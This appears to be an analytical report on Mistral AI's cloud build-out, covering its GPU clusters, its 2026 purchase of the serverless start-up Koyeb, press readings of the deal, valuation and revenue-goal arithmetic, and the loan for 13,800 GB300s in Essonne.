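According to Mistral's timeline, racks of GB200s, the first Grace Blackwell model, arrived in July 2025, while the company was still developing the software to run them. In December the first GB300s, which use Blackwell Ultra, arrived, and an alpha (early test) version of the software was running on the GB200s. Production use began in February 2026.

The Essonne site took longer. The law firm Linklaters, which advised the banks that financed 13,800 GB300s there, said the site would start operating in the second quarter of 2026.

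| Promise | Date promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First part of the 18,000-GPU cluster running (Fluidstack) | Summer 2025 | Racks arrived in July; alpha software running in December |
| Essonne data centre running (DCD) | End of 2025 | Start of operation due in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Mistral Compute launched (Computer Weekly) | Early 2026 | Production use in February 2026; first outside customers in March |

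Mistral roughly kept to the launch date reported in June, but the construction dates given before the announcement slipped by several months. Mistral's website now advertises "Zero to cloud in under a year", which is fair if the count starts in April 2025, though the agreement for the Essonne site was already most of a year old by then.

The five months between the first racks and the alpha are not surprising. The 72 GPUs in each rack work almost as a single machine, which is useful for large models but means that one fault can disrupt a lot of hardware. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests GPU clouds, considered it reasonable to guarantee 99.9% uptime for individual servers, which allows about nine hours of downtime a year, but only 99% for whole racks, which allows about 88.

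Mistral's timeline does not give the location of the July racks. In June 2026 Nvidia said that Mistral's first deployment, of 18,000 GB200 "systems", was already operating, and in the same passage described the Bruyères-le-Châtel data centre as still under construction. If that is accurate, the first racks were probably somewhere else in 2025, although the press had placed all 18,000 GPUs in Essonne.

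Another possibility is that the 13,800 GB300s in Essonne were part of the 18,000 GPUs, from both generations, planned in June 2025. In that case, only 4,200 would have been GB200s, or about 58 racks, and the December alpha would have been running on less than a quarter of the promised hardware. Nvidia's 2026 statement contradicts this, but Nvidia had been careless with the same number once before.

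### The outside review

While Mistral was installing its racks, SemiAnalysis assessed 84 GPU cloud providers on ten criteria, including security, networking, reliability and price (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*). It tested each cloud for about five days and interviewed more than 140 users. Testing closed on 15 September, two months after Mistral's first racks arrived and about three months before its alpha.

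Mistral was rated "Unavailable", a label within the "Not Recommended" group for services that interested the reviewers but that they could not test because the provider had not launched, had sold out or served only governments. Nanos, Nishball and Patel did not say in *Mistral* which reason applied, though it is fairly clear from the timeline that Mistral had not launched. They described it as a model developer that had bought computing capacity and was now adding a neocloud, and said they looked forward to testing it.

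The review therefore does not assess the quality of Mistral's cloud. It does confirm that outsiders still could not try it five months after the announcement, even with a president's endorsement. This was familiar to Nanos and colleagues, whose definition of "Unavailable" mentions providers whose marketing suggests they have already launched.

Their results for other companies also suggest how much work remained once the racks were in place. Some providers first installed the scheduler SLURM about a week before handing over a cluster for testing. Downloading a standard 22-gigabyte package of AI software took less than ten seconds on CoreWeave and more than four minutes on many of the lower-rated clouds. Mistral was a customer of CoreWeave, the only company to get the top rating, so it knew what a good service looked like, but its own future customers could rent from CoreWeave too.

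### What was still missing in January 2026

At the turn of the year, Mistral had GPUs and working test software, but its new cloud had no outside customers and the GB200s were not yet in production. Mistral had raised €1.7 billion in September, so it could afford to continue.

Mistral did not train its main model that winter on the new machines either. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* says the company trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s, GPUs from the generation before Blackwell. Mistral had rented clusters of H200s from CoreWeave. According to CoreWeave, GB200s trained Mistral's models 2.5 times faster than H200s. If that figure held at scale, 18,000 GB200s would do the work of 45,000 H200s, or 15 times what Mistral used for Large 3. A supplier's best result is unlikely to hold across such a large cluster, but even half that capacity would have been a large addition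 for a company of Mistral's size.

Businesses that wanted Mistral's products on a European cloud had to use another company's cloud. In late November, *A New Era of Sovereign AI* (2025), from the French software company Dassault Systèmes, announced that Mistral's enterprise assistant and its AI Studio, a platform for building AI applications, were available on Dassault's cloud, Outscale.

In June Mistral had promised everything from bare metal to a fully managed platform, but the managed part was the least visible. Mistral now had GPUs, and it had been selling models and applications for two years. According to the timeline, an "alpha stack" was running in December, but its contents aren't listed. Mistral had not yet shown a serverless service like Koyeb's.

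## February 2026: the purchase of Koyeb and the plan for its technology

Mistral announced on 17 February 2026 that it had agreed to buy Koyeb. This was its first acquisition, announced in the same month that Mistral Compute went into production use. Mistral said the purchase was a step towards "a full-stack AI champion" (Landauro, 2026, *France's AI company Mistral buys cloud service startup Koyeb*).

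The companies did not disclose the price. *Breaking Down Mistral AI's Bargain Acquihire Of Koyeb*, a subscriber-only article in French Tech Journal, later drew on new disclosures about the amount and structure of the deal. An acquihire is the purchase of a company mainly to get its staff. The price was probably small for Mistral, which had been worth €11.7 billion the previous September (Landauro mistakenly gives this figure in dollars), since Koyeb had raised only $8.6 million in total.

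According to Chambers' *Walter Billet advised Koyeb's founders and financial shareholders*, the sellers were Koyeb's founders and its financial shareholders, including Serena and ISAI, the two funds that had led its investment rounds. They agreed to sell their shares, so Mistral was buying the whole company, including its software, customers and contracts for rented servers, rather than just hiring its engineers.

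### Who joined, and whether the deal closed

Koyeb's team probably had 16 people. Landauro reported 13 employees and three co-founders, and SiliconANGLE gives the same total, but Techzine's *Mistral AI secures its first acquisition with Koyeb* counts 13 people including the founders. The team was to join Mistral's engineers in March, under chief technology officer Timothée Lacroix. Koyeb said the entire team would work only on Mistral Compute.

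The two companies had signed a "definitive agreement" in February. Such a contract binds both sides, but the shares change hands only once the parties have met the closing conditions. Koyeb mentioned these conditions without listing them. SiliconANGLE's report that Mistral "has acquired" Koyeb was therefore premature.

Neither company seems to have announced a closing date. The best evidence that the deal went through is from September, when *Mistral AI boucle le rachat d'une start-up spécialisée dans la pub* (Paquette and Rees, 2026) listed Koyeb among the companies Mistral had already bought. The article was about another Mistral purchase that was about to close. If the team moved on schedule, the Koyeb sale probably closed in or around March.

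### A serverless layer for Mistral Compute

Mistral named several uses for what it was buying, the largest of which was to fill the gap in its cloud between the GPUs and the models. Neither company published a technical plan, so the estimates below of how much work remained are inferences from how the two had built their systems.

By February Mistral had racks of GPUs in production and some software, such as tools for managing encryption keys. Koyeb had a finished product with paying customers and was running tens of thousands of applications on bare-metal servers in 10 locations. *Koyeb Joins Mistral AI to Signal Wind of Change for AI Infrastructure* describes customers using it for inference, experimental code in sandboxes and full production services. Many of the applications were probably small web programs that needed a fraction of one ordinary processor and were idle much of the time,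 so their number isn't directly comparable to Mistral's 18,000 GPUs.

The first difficulty was the hardware. Koyeb rented out GPUs in groups of up to eight, while each of Mistral's racks connects 72. Koyeb's virtual machines keep customers apart, but the GPUs in a rack also exchange data directly over their own fast links. The software would have to divide those links too before two customers could safely share a rack.

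The ordinary processor in those racks, Nvidia's Grace, uses the Arm design found in most phones. Most servers use the older x86 design from Intel and AMD, and a program compiled for one won't run on the other without slow emulation. Koyeb could rebuild applications for customers who supply source code, but those who upload finished container images would have to rebuild them for Arm themselves.

Koyeb's control software was another problem because it ran on Google's cloud in Belgium. Leaving it there would be embarrassing for Mistral, which was selling its cloud as an alternative to the American providers, though the choice had been reasonable for a small start-up. Moving the software is delicate because every build, deployment and restart on the platform goes through it.

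### Scaling inference and keeping GPUs busy

Mistral had been running models for paying customers since 2023, so it must already have had a way to add copies when traffic rose. Techzine reported that Koyeb would help Mistral's inference teams do this more efficiently. Scale-to-zero adds little for Mistral's most popular models, which are in use at all hours. It is more useful for models that are used less often, such as one that an insurer has fine-tuned and uses only on weekday mornings.

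Koyeb's autoscaler would need new measurements to serve language models. One of its targets is requests per second, which works well for web pages because they take roughly similar effort. But if two copies of a language model each receive ten requests a second, and one writes 100-token answers while the other writes 2,000-token reports, the first has to produce 1,000 tokens a second and the second 20,000. Koyeb could also scale on response time, but users are already waiting by the time that rises, and a new copy of a large model takes minutes to load. A better autoscaler would count the tokens waiting in the queue and start loading new copies early.

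Mistral also expected Koyeb to help it use GPUs more efficiently, and the sums here are large. At the earlier estimate of about $1 an hour for a GPU's hardware, one percentage point of idle time across 18,000 GPUs costs

180 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $1 = about $1.6 million a year.

Using another six percentage points of capacity for one year would be worth more than Koyeb had raised in total. The $1 figure comes from an older generation of servers, and Blackwell hardware costs more, so the saving is probably higher.

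Mistral was already using the same chips for customers by day and training by night. Koyeb's software reacts in seconds or minutes, so in principle Mistral could switch machines between the two many times a day. To make this work, the program that places customers' applications and the program that places training jobs need matching information about which machines are free. The training job must also save its progress before it gives up a GPU. Koyeb had never had to do this, because it had no large training jobs of its own. Its experience was in packing many customers onto shared machines without letting them interfere with one another.

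### Models on customers' own hardware

Most of Mistral's customers ran its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts. SiliconANGLE reported that Koyeb would improve this part of the business too. Mistral could supply the models and engineers to install them, but a bank that installs a model also needs software to start copies of it, replace failed copies and route requests. Koyeb had such software and already offered large customers the option to run its platform on their own premises.

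Koyeb had built the platform as a service that it operated itself, with one set of control software for all customers. But a defence company may forbid any outside connection, so Mistral would have to package the control software to run inside the customer's building and let the customer's own staff upgrade and repair it. Many large companies also already use Kubernetes, while Koyeb runs applications with Nomad, and their IT departments may not want to maintain a second system.

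The financial benefit is also smaller on-premises. A customer who owns the GPU has already paid for it, so putting a model to sleep saves only some electricity unless there is other work to run. This makes the software useful on-premises mainly to companies that need to run several models on the same machines.

### Sandboxes and MCP servers

Mistral already had a sandboxing feature for users of its code-generating models, and SiliconANGLE reported that the company would use Koyeb's technology to improve that feature. Koyeb's sandboxes could support thousands of agents a day.

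This was probably the easiest part to integrate. A sandbox receives some code and files and returns a result, so Mistral's assistant could call Koyeb's existing service over the internet without anything having to be moved first. But Koyeb rented its servers mainly from American suppliers, and a customer who had chosen Mistral to keep data under European control might object if an agent copied a spreadsheet to one of them. Mistral could solve this by running the sandboxes in its own data centres, but it had bought those for GPUs, and most sandboxes need only an ordinary processor.

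Sandboxes may also help with training, though neither company mentioned this. Developers often improve coding models by having them write many programs, running each one, and rewarding the model for those that pass a test. This requires many short-lived environments, which Koyeb sells.

In its announcement, Mistral treated MCP servers as something it already supported, and Koyeb gave it a cheap way to host them. But hosting is the simpler part. A server that can search a company's personnel files has to identify the employee making each request, and it needs passwords or keys for the database. Koyeb left developers to decide how to handle both. To offer such servers as a built-in part of its assistant, Mistral would have to connect them to each customer's login and permission system.

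### Why the same software can't run a large training cluster

Raising Koyeb's limit of eight GPUs per instance would not be enough to train a large model, because the platform is built for applications whose copies can work independently, and the copies in a training run depend on each other.

An application that runs as 100 copies can start with 40 and add the rest as machines become free, but a training run that needs 300 servers cannot start with 299. If a cluster has 400 free servers and two training runs each need 300, software that assigns machines one at a time may give 200 to each, and both runs will wait forever. Schedulers for training avoid this by reserving all the machines a job needs before it starts.

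A server failure also disrupts training much more than it disrupts running a chatbot. The 3,000 GPUs that trained Mistral Large 3 would fill 375 eight-GPU servers. If each server breaks down once every two years, one of the 375 fails about every two days. When the servers are running separate copies of a chatbot, a failure removes less than 0.3% of capacity, and the platform starts another copy elsewhere. When they are training one model, the whole run stops until the software finds a spare server, reloads the last saved state on every machine and restarts them together. If the run saves its state once an hour, a failure wastes an average of half an hour on 3,000 GPUs, or 1,500 GPU-hours, plus the time to restart.

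The GPUs in a training run also exchange results continually, so the scheduler should put them close together on the fastest part of the network. Koyeb's encrypting proxy suits web requests, but it would slow these exchanges badly, so a training run would have to bypass it.

Koyeb could still be a good purchase, because Mistral already had its own training software and had promised to offer it to customers. Mistral would probably use each system for what it did well, its own for training and Koyeb's for inference, applications and sandboxes. The hard part would be sharing machines between the two systems.

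### What Koyeb told its customers

Koyeb said its platform would continue without disruption and become "a core component of Mistral Compute" over the coming months. Koyeb would keep billing customers and supporting them through the same channels, and they did not need a Mistral account. Nothing changed for customers on the Pro, Scale or Enterprise plans.

New customers now needed a payment method and one of the three paid plans, and Koyeb planned to remove Starter, its free plan. Organisations already on Starter could stay, though Koyeb did not promise for how long. Koyeb explained that a free tier is "operationally intensive". That is believable for a team of 16, since free computing attracts people who want to mine cryptocurrency or send spam, and staff have to stop them. But many developers first try a platform through a free account, so Koyeb was giving up future customers to save its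 engineers' time.

Koyeb answered "Not immediately" to the question of whether customers' data would go to Mistral, and said it would announce any change. Its answer did not cover what would happen to applications outside Europe. Koyeb let customers run applications in Washington, Singapore and Tokyo, while Mistral's own data centres were in France, with another planned in Sweden. To make Koyeb part of Mistral Compute, Mistral would have to keep renting servers in those three cities or ask customers to move their applications.

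Users hardly reacted in public. An archived copy of Koyeb's notice on its community forum has four likes and no replies. Worried users may have used the private chat or started looking for another provider, so the lack of replies is weak evidence that users were content.

### The team and the product

If Mistral mainly wanted the engineers, Koyeb's customers had reason to worry, because buyers often close the product once the staff have moved. Mistral's later purchases fit that pattern better than the Koyeb purchase does. In September 2026 it bought Pimento, a Paris company that makes advertising images with AI. Dina's *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026* (2026) reported that Mistral mainly wanted the staff, who would work on its chatbot. Paquette and Rees put the price at about €3.8 million and wondered what would happen to the advertising business.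 Dina cites the news site Sifted's figure of €12.7 million in cash and shares. In November, Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral rachète SkipLabs et crée une équipe dédiée aux langages* (2026) reported that the six employees of the start-up SkipLabs were joining a new team at Mistral, partly to develop ways to check code written by AI agents.

Koyeb's staff were to continue developing the software they had already built, whereas Pimento's staff moved to a different product. Lacroix gave Koyeb's "product and expertise" as the reason for buying it. Mistral also had an immediate use for the product in the managed platform it had promised customers but not yet delivered.

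Koyeb's engineers were probably worth more to Mistral than its code. Several of the main parts of Koyeb's platform, including Cloud Hypervisor and Kata Containers, are free to download, and Mistral could have assembled something similar from them. Learning what goes wrong when thousands of unrelated customers run programs on the same servers would have taken longer, and Koyeb's founders had spent ten years building and operating cloud platforms before they started Koyeb. Much of the code would need rewriting for Mistral's hardware anyway, and the engineers who wrote it were best able to do that.

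## February 2026: how the press and analysts read the deal

Mistral and Koyeb supplied most of the facts in the first reports of the purchase. Mistral issued a statement and a LinkedIn post, and Koyeb published a blog post with answers for its customers. Constellation Research, a technology research firm, wrote a note that consists almost entirely of quotations from Koyeb's post. ITdaily mainly restated the announcements. Journalists had no price or technical plan to go on, so they had to interpret the deal themselves, and several reached a view close to Mistral's own account.

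### Full stack, geopolitics or margins

TechCrunch stressed that Mistral was becoming a full-stack company, a term Mistral had used in its own LinkedIn post. This described the plan accurately but overstated Mistral's progress, because in February Mistral had no serverless layer of its own, only a signed contract to buy Koyeb's.

The Next Web's *Mistral AI buys cloud startup Koyeb* called owning more of the AI business "both a business move and a geopolitical statement". Mistral had just announced a €1.2 billion investment in Swedish data centres and had long offered itself as an alternative to AWS, Microsoft and Google, but the geopolitical reading was the article's own interpretation, and it quoted no outside analyst. Koyeb's founders gave that reading little support. They hoped to speed up the building of AI infrastructure in Europe, but otherwise wrote about customers and locations worldwide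 and did not mention sovereignty or the American clouds.

The geopolitical reading of the deal came from Mistral's announcement six days earlier that it would build a data centre in Sweden. In DCNN's *Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter to build data centre in Sweden*, Mensch says the investment "lays the foundation for a European AI cloud". Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* (2026) reports that he urged companies and governments to buy European technology, though he also described Mistral as "really a global company". The same day he told the Financial Times that Mistral offered computing "fully independent from U.S. players", according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. The Decoder pointed out that some of Mistral's products still ran on American hyperscalers' servers. Koyeb would at first add to that dependence, since it rented most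 of its servers from American suppliers.

IO+'s *Mistral AI buys Koyeb to power EU AI sovereignty* (2026) stated the political reading of the deal in its headline. An "AI-powered news editor" called Laio wrote the article under human supervision, so it is weak evidence of what anyone in the industry thought.

In an article reproduced in longform.social's *Mistral AI deepens compute ambitions with Koyeb acquisition* (2026), InfoWorld asked whether companies were getting "a viable alternative to US cloud giants" or whether Mistral was simply integrating vertically to improve its margins and performance. Vertical integration means taking over work that suppliers used to do, in this case running the machines.

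Mistral could do both. If it mainly wanted better margins, its GPUs would mostly run its own models, and customers would notice only lower prices or faster answers. If it was building a real alternative, a company with no interest in Mistral's models could move its AI work there. The Koyeb purchase is slight evidence for the second reading, because Mistral bought a platform that runs anyone's code, when all it needed to run its own models more cheaply was a better autoscaler.

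InfoWorld also suggested that model developers want more of the stack so they can lock customers in. Koyeb's software isn't very good for that. Its customers can supply standard container images, which also run on other clouds, and anyone can run Mistral's open-weight models elsewhere. Mistral's closed models and enterprise assistant probably tie customers to the company more tightly than Koyeb's platform would.

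Techzine, too, read the deal as vertical integration, and compared it with Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. Mistral and OpenAI both wanted to depend less on other firms' clouds, but the comparison is limited by scale, since Stargate was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and Koyeb was a 16-person company. Techzine also predicted, correctly, that Mistral would buy more companies. Mensch had said in January that he was looking at "a few opportunities", according to Citizen Digital's *French AI firm Mistral expects Ksh.150 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026), and by September Mistral was on its third acquisition of the year.

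The French technology newsletter Cafétech was less enthusiastic about the deal. Its article *Les nouvelles ambitions de Mistral* called the purchase modest in size but a sign that Mistral now wanted to compete with the three big American clouds. It also named two competitors that most of the coverage overlooked, S3NS and Bleu, which are French "trusted clouds" built on Google's and Microsoft's technology respectively. A French bank nervous about American clouds could therefore choose either one instead of Mistral, although neither would free it from American software.

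### Was Mistral a neocloud?

Some analysts had called Mistral a neocloud well before it bought Koyeb. Structure Research's *Semiconductor equipment manufacturer ASML leads Mistral AI’s latest funding round*, a note on the September 2025 funding round, introduces the company as "France-based neocloud Mistral AI". Mistral's cloud was not yet running even test software then. Nanos and colleagues were more careful that autumn, treating the neocloud as an addition to Mistral's main business.

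Structure Research itself later gave a more modest description. In *Mistral AI acquires Koyeb for serverless platform; building compute infrastructure service*, Shih (2026) wrote on 1 April that Mistral was still building the computing service. InfoWorld, by contrast, reported that some analysts saw Mistral approaching an "AI hyperscaler" with a narrower focus. This is a stretch, because Mistral had neither a hyperscaler's size nor its range of services.

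The term "neocloud" didn't fit Mistral in February either, because its new cloud got its first outside customers only in March. In January, Maddyness listed licences and subscriptions as the company's sources of revenue, but not computing.

Koyeb fitted the neocloud label better than Mistral did. It had been renting GPUs to the public since June 2024, though in small numbers and on other companies' hardware. Once the sale closed, Mistral would own a small GPU cloud with paying customers as well as a large one that was just starting up. It would still differ from a neocloud such as CoreWeave because it had its own models.

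Nearly all of Mistral's revenue must have come from models and software, so anyone reading its accounts who took the label literally would wrongly assume that rented GPUs had produced it.

### What the two analysts argued

InfoWorld's article was unusual in quoting outside analysts. One of them, Prabhu Ram, who heads the industry research group at CyberMedia Research, thought Koyeb would help Mistral install models on customers' premises, use its GPUs better and scale inference. Mistral had listed the same three benefits in its announcement, so his agreement adds little independent evidence.

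Ram's more useful point was about hybrid deployment, in which a company runs some of its AI on its own machines and some in a cloud. A bank might, for example, keep the model that reads customers' account records in its own building and use a cloud for its public chatbot or for extra capacity at busy times. Ram expected this to appeal to regulated companies in both Europe and the United States. American demand is plausible, since a US hospital or bank may also have to keep data on its own machines, even if it doesn't care about European sovereignty. About 40% of Mistral's revenue already came from outside Europe, according to The Decoder's figures.

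To offer a proper hybrid service, though, Mistral would need the same software in both places, so that a customer could move an application without rebuilding it. Mistral still had to adapt Koyeb's platform for that, and Ram did not estimate how long that would take.

Ram also named four areas in which Mistral trailed the hyperscalers: the maturity of its ecosystem, access to GPUs, depth of execution and cost efficiency. The ecosystem is everything a customer expects around the GPUs, such as databases, security tools, third-party software and engineers who already know the system. Koyeb could do little about the ecosystem in the short run, and it had no large stock of GPUs to contribute. Its engineers would help with execution, since they had run a public cloud and Mistral had not. They could also cut costs by reducing idle time, but they could not lower the price Mistral paid for chips or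 loans. The purchase therefore addressed perhaps a third of Ram's list and left the expensive problems unsolved.

Neil Shah, who heads research at Counterpoint Research, another market-research firm, began with capital spending, the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. He thought Koyeb mattered because Mistral's spending was modest. A company that cannot buy many more GPUs has to get more work out of those it has. Suppose better software raised the share of time that Mistral's 18,000 GPUs spent on useful work from 50% to 70%. The extra output would equal

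18,000 × (70 ÷ 50) − 18,000 = 7,200 more GPUs at the old rate of use.

This would be a large gain from a small purchase for a company of Mistral's size. Nobody has published the real percentages, however. A cluster that switches to training at night may already be busy more than half the time, so the gain could be smaller.

Shah nonetheless thought it seemed "unlikely at this point" that Mistral could compete with the hyperscalers in general-purpose inference, which he defined as running all kinds of models for companies and consumers. His argument is convincing. Hyperscalers also have autoscaling software, so efficiency helps Mistral make up for its small budget but doesn't give it an advantage over them. Large providers also have an advantage in general inference because larger pools of GPUs stand idle less and they can keep spare machines ready in many regions.

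Shah saw better prospects in specialised work and in what he called sovereign AI, where companies and public bodies want local control. Some of those customers may accept higher prices or fewer services in return. He did not estimate how many such customers there were, and whether Mistral's cloud can pay for itself depends largely on that number.

### The September 2025 round

Mistral had a large budget, though a modest one compared with the hyperscalers'. In September 2025 it had raised €1.7 billion, more than in all its earlier rounds combined. Orrick (2025), the law firm that advised Mistral, puts the earlier rounds at €105 million and €385 million in 2023 and €600 million in 2024. Including the September round, Mistral had raised €2.79 billion.

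ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to manufacture advanced chips, led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round with €1.3 billion. It became Mistral's main shareholder, with around 11%, according to *Europe's most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. ASML was also a Mistral customer, but it doesn't make GPUs, so its investment did not solve Mistral's GPU supply problem. Nvidia, which sells GPUs, had already invested in Mistral and also took part in this round.

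The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion post-money (including the new cash), or €10 billion before the investment. Mistral said the money would fund its scientific research, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). Five months later, Mistral committed €1.2 billion to Sweden alone.

Several reports confused euros with dollars when they gave Mistral's valuation. At the exchange rate of the time, €11.7 billion was about $13.8 billion, the figure in Slator's *Mistral Series C at 1.7bn EUR*. Reuters' report on the Koyeb deal gave $11.7 billion, which is about $2.1 billion too low.

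Some reports also misstated the Swedish investment. BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026) has the wrong currency in its headline, though its text correctly gives the sum as €1.2 billion ($1.42 billion). The Decoder used the right currency but converted the sum to roughly $1.3 billion, which is too low.

### Thirty-four times revenue

Mensch told the Financial Times on 11 February that Mistral's annualised revenue was "north of $400 million", up from $20 million a year earlier. That implies revenue of a little over $33 million in the previous month.

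Sharecast News' *Mistral invests in Swedish infrastructure as annual revenues top $400m* (2026) explains the measure correctly, but its headline suggests that Mistral earned that much in a year. If sales had grown at a steady rate from the first figure to the second, Mistral would have taken in only about $140 million over those 12 months.

Mistral's valuation of $13.8 billion was about 34 times its annualised revenue of $400 million. In *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, Asplund of Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, made the same calculation for Mistral's competitors.

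| Company | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue | Revenue compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | $13.8 billion | $400 million | 34 | about 20 times |
| Cohere | $7 billion | $240 million | 29 | 3.9 times |
| Anthropic | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | about 9 times |
| OpenAI | $500 billion | $20 billion | 25 | 3.3 times |

Mistral looks the most expensive relative to revenue. Its faster growth could explain that, although growing twentyfold from $20 million is much easier than growing ninefold to $14 billion. The currency mistake would almost erase the difference, because $11.7 billion is 29 times Mistral's revenue, the same multiple as Cohere's.

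Cohere, a Canadian company, also sells AI to businesses and governments. According to Asplund, it runs its models on customers' existing infrastructure instead of building its own. Its multiple was still fairly close to Mistral's, so investors did not obviously need a cloud to justify such a price.

The figures in Mistral's row also come from different dates. Investors set the valuation in September, when Mistral reported €300 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Maddyness. They therefore valued the company at about 39 times that revenue. Annual recurring revenue counts subscriptions and contracts that a company expects to continue, so it is not quite the same as one month's sales times 12.

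If the two measures are roughly comparable, most of the twentyfold growth had happened by September. The September figure of €300 million was about $354 million, so reaching $400 million by January took growth of only about 3% a month. Mensch said "north of" $400 million, so the January figure may have been higher, but it would have to be much higher to change this conclusion. None of the February reports on the Koyeb deal mentioned this slowdown.

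### What the billion meant

The same valuation is about 14 times Mistral's goal of $1 billion in revenue. That multiple would be low compared with those of the other companies in the table, if Mistral reached the goal. But journalists disagreed about what the goal was.

Mensch had first mentioned the revenue goal on Bloomberg TV at Davos on 22 January. Asked about revenue, he said, "We should cross a billion by the end of the year." AFP reported this as more than €1 billion in revenue in 2026, and Malay Mail's *French AI firm Mistral invests €1.2b in first overseas data centres* (2026) repeated the figure on 11 February. That same day, according to The Decoder, the Financial Times gave the goal as $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. Techzine wrote of $1 billion "in revenue for 2026".

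The difference is large. Suppose sales were $33 million in January and then grew by the same percentage every month:

| Meaning of the goal | Growth needed per month | Revenue earned in 2026 | Annualised revenue in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue reaches $1 billion in December | 9% | about $660 million | $1 billion |
| Mistral earns $1 billion during 2026 | 16% | $1 billion | about $2 billion |

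Mensch most likely meant annualised revenue at the end of the year. A company "crosses" a level of annualised revenue at some point, and the Financial Times, which had interviewed him about this measure, reported the goal that way. Tech Jacks Solutions, a weaker source, gives a target that fits this reading, at $80 million a month, or about $960 million annualised, by the end of 2026.

Mistral did not clear up the confusion. According to the official record of the Assemblée nationale, Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry in May that the company was aiming for "1 milliard de revenus" by the end of the year, which can be read either way. VentureBeat reported that month that Mistral was targeting €1 billion in revenue for 2026, which sounds like money earned during the year.

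It was also unclear whether the goal was $1 billion or €1 billion (about $1.18 billion). Even the dollar goal required growth of about 9% a month, roughly three times the pace since September.

### How much would come from computing

Mistral did not say in February how much of the billion it expected to earn from renting out computing power. Cafetech considered the cloud a potentially important source of growth but gave no figure either.

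The size of the cluster gives a rough limit. If Mistral had rented out all 18,000 GPUs around the clock at $2.50 an hour, Koyeb's price for an H100, it would have earned

18,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.50 = about $394 million a year.

Blackwell GPUs are faster and should rent for more. But Mistral needed many of its GPUs for training and for running its own models, and no cloud rents out its GPUs every hour. If Mistral rented out half the cluster at that price, it would earn about $200 million a year, a third of the $600 million it still had to add. Models and software probably had to bring in most of the rest, at least until Mistral had more data centres.

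Building data centres would use up money quickly. Mensch said at Davos that in 2026 Mistral would spend about as much on chips and related infrastructure as it hoped to make in revenue. Cafetech doubted that the company's cash could cover its investment in Sweden, even larger ones in France and its operating losses. The newsletter also questioned whether data centres would pay off over time, because GPUs were becoming obsolete ever faster.

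Cafetech wrote that Mistral might raise more from investors, find a large strategic partner or go public. It did not mention borrowing, although Mensch had told the Financial Times that Mistral had easy access to debt and so did not need to go public that year.

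## February to June 2026: paying for data centres and chips

On 30 March 2026, Mistral announced a loan of $830 million from seven banks, less than seven weeks after Mensch told the Financial Times that the company had easy access to debt. The loan was Mistral's first debt, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026). It was for GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel, the Essonne site where Eclairion was building a data centre. Between February and May, Mistral also announced sites in Sweden and at Les Ulis, also in Essonne. At all three sites, it rents space in another company's data centre and installs its own computers, so much of its money goes on chips, which lose value far faster than buildings.

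### 18,000 GPUs or 13,800

Mistral's first GPUs in service were GB200s. According to Mistral AI's timeline, they were in production in February 2026 and the first external customers arrived in March. In February they presumably ran Mistral's own models, for instance to answer chatbot questions. The timeline does not include the customers' names or number.

The number of GB200s is harder to establish. insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025) reported an original plan for 18,000 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and the loan a year later was for 13,800 GB300s at the same site. Together these figures don't establish that Mistral had 31,800 GPUs.

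The electricity supply is again the best check on the number of chips. Linklaters, the banks' law firm, wrote that the GB300s would bring Mistral's powered capacity to 44 MW, which appears to be a total for the whole company. The GB300s fill 192 racks, which need 23 MW at 120 kilowatts each. Another 18,000 GB200s would need 30 MW, bringing the total to 53 MW before cooling, 9 MW above the capacity Linklaters gave. Unless the GB200s were in a building that Linklaters did not count, the 13,800 GB300s were probably part of the 18,000, leaving only about 4,200 GB200s.

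Nvidia's June 2026 mention of 18,000 GB200 "systems" is weak evidence against this, because the wording closely follows the company's confusing 2025 press release. The figure of 13,800 GB300s is more reliable, because law firms on both sides of the loan gave it.

### Bruyères-le-Châtel after Fluidstack

Eclairion belongs to the investment firm HPC Group and has received €160 million from the asset manager Tikehau Capital, according to Data Center Map's *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel*.

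On 18 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Fluidstack, which was due to deliver the cluster there, had left the project. According to The Energy Mag's summary, Fluidstack also dropped a planned 1 GW data centre at Bosquel in northern France. It was concentrating on the United States, where it had a $50 billion agreement to build data centres for Anthropic. The "$11B" in The Energy Mag's headline is roughly the cost of Bosquel alone, so it doesn't measure what Mistral lost. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) also mentions Fluidstack's change of plan, but both it and The Energy Mag repeat Bloomberg's account, so the evidence for the exit is one good report.

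Mistral took on the work itself. Linklaters describes the loan, announced 12 days after Bloomberg's report, as paying for the "installation, operation and maintenance" of the GPUs, which is close to the job Fluidstack had been given. In May, StorageReview's *VAST Data Powers Mistral Compute AI Factories on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* reported that Mistral Compute would operate the GB300s itself. None of the companies seems to have said that Mistral did this because Fluidstack had gone. Mistral had been developing its own cloud software since the previous summer and may have meant to run the cluster anyway. A loan from seven banks also takes longer than 12 days to arrange, so Mistral must have known for some time that it would be buying these chips.

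By the time of the loan, the site's opening had been delayed to the second quarter of 2026. On 29 May, W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) called it an "existing 40 MW training site", while Nvidia wrote in June that Mistral was still building it. Both may be right, because Eclairion's data centre consists of separate containers and Mistral could have used some while others were still empty. Mistral's website now lists GB300s among the GPUs it offers, so at least some were probably in service by December 2026. Mistral does not seem to have announced that the site is finished.

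According to Linklaters, Mistral would use the site's GPUs to train its own models and run inference, and its customers would train models there too, so "training site" is too narrow a description.

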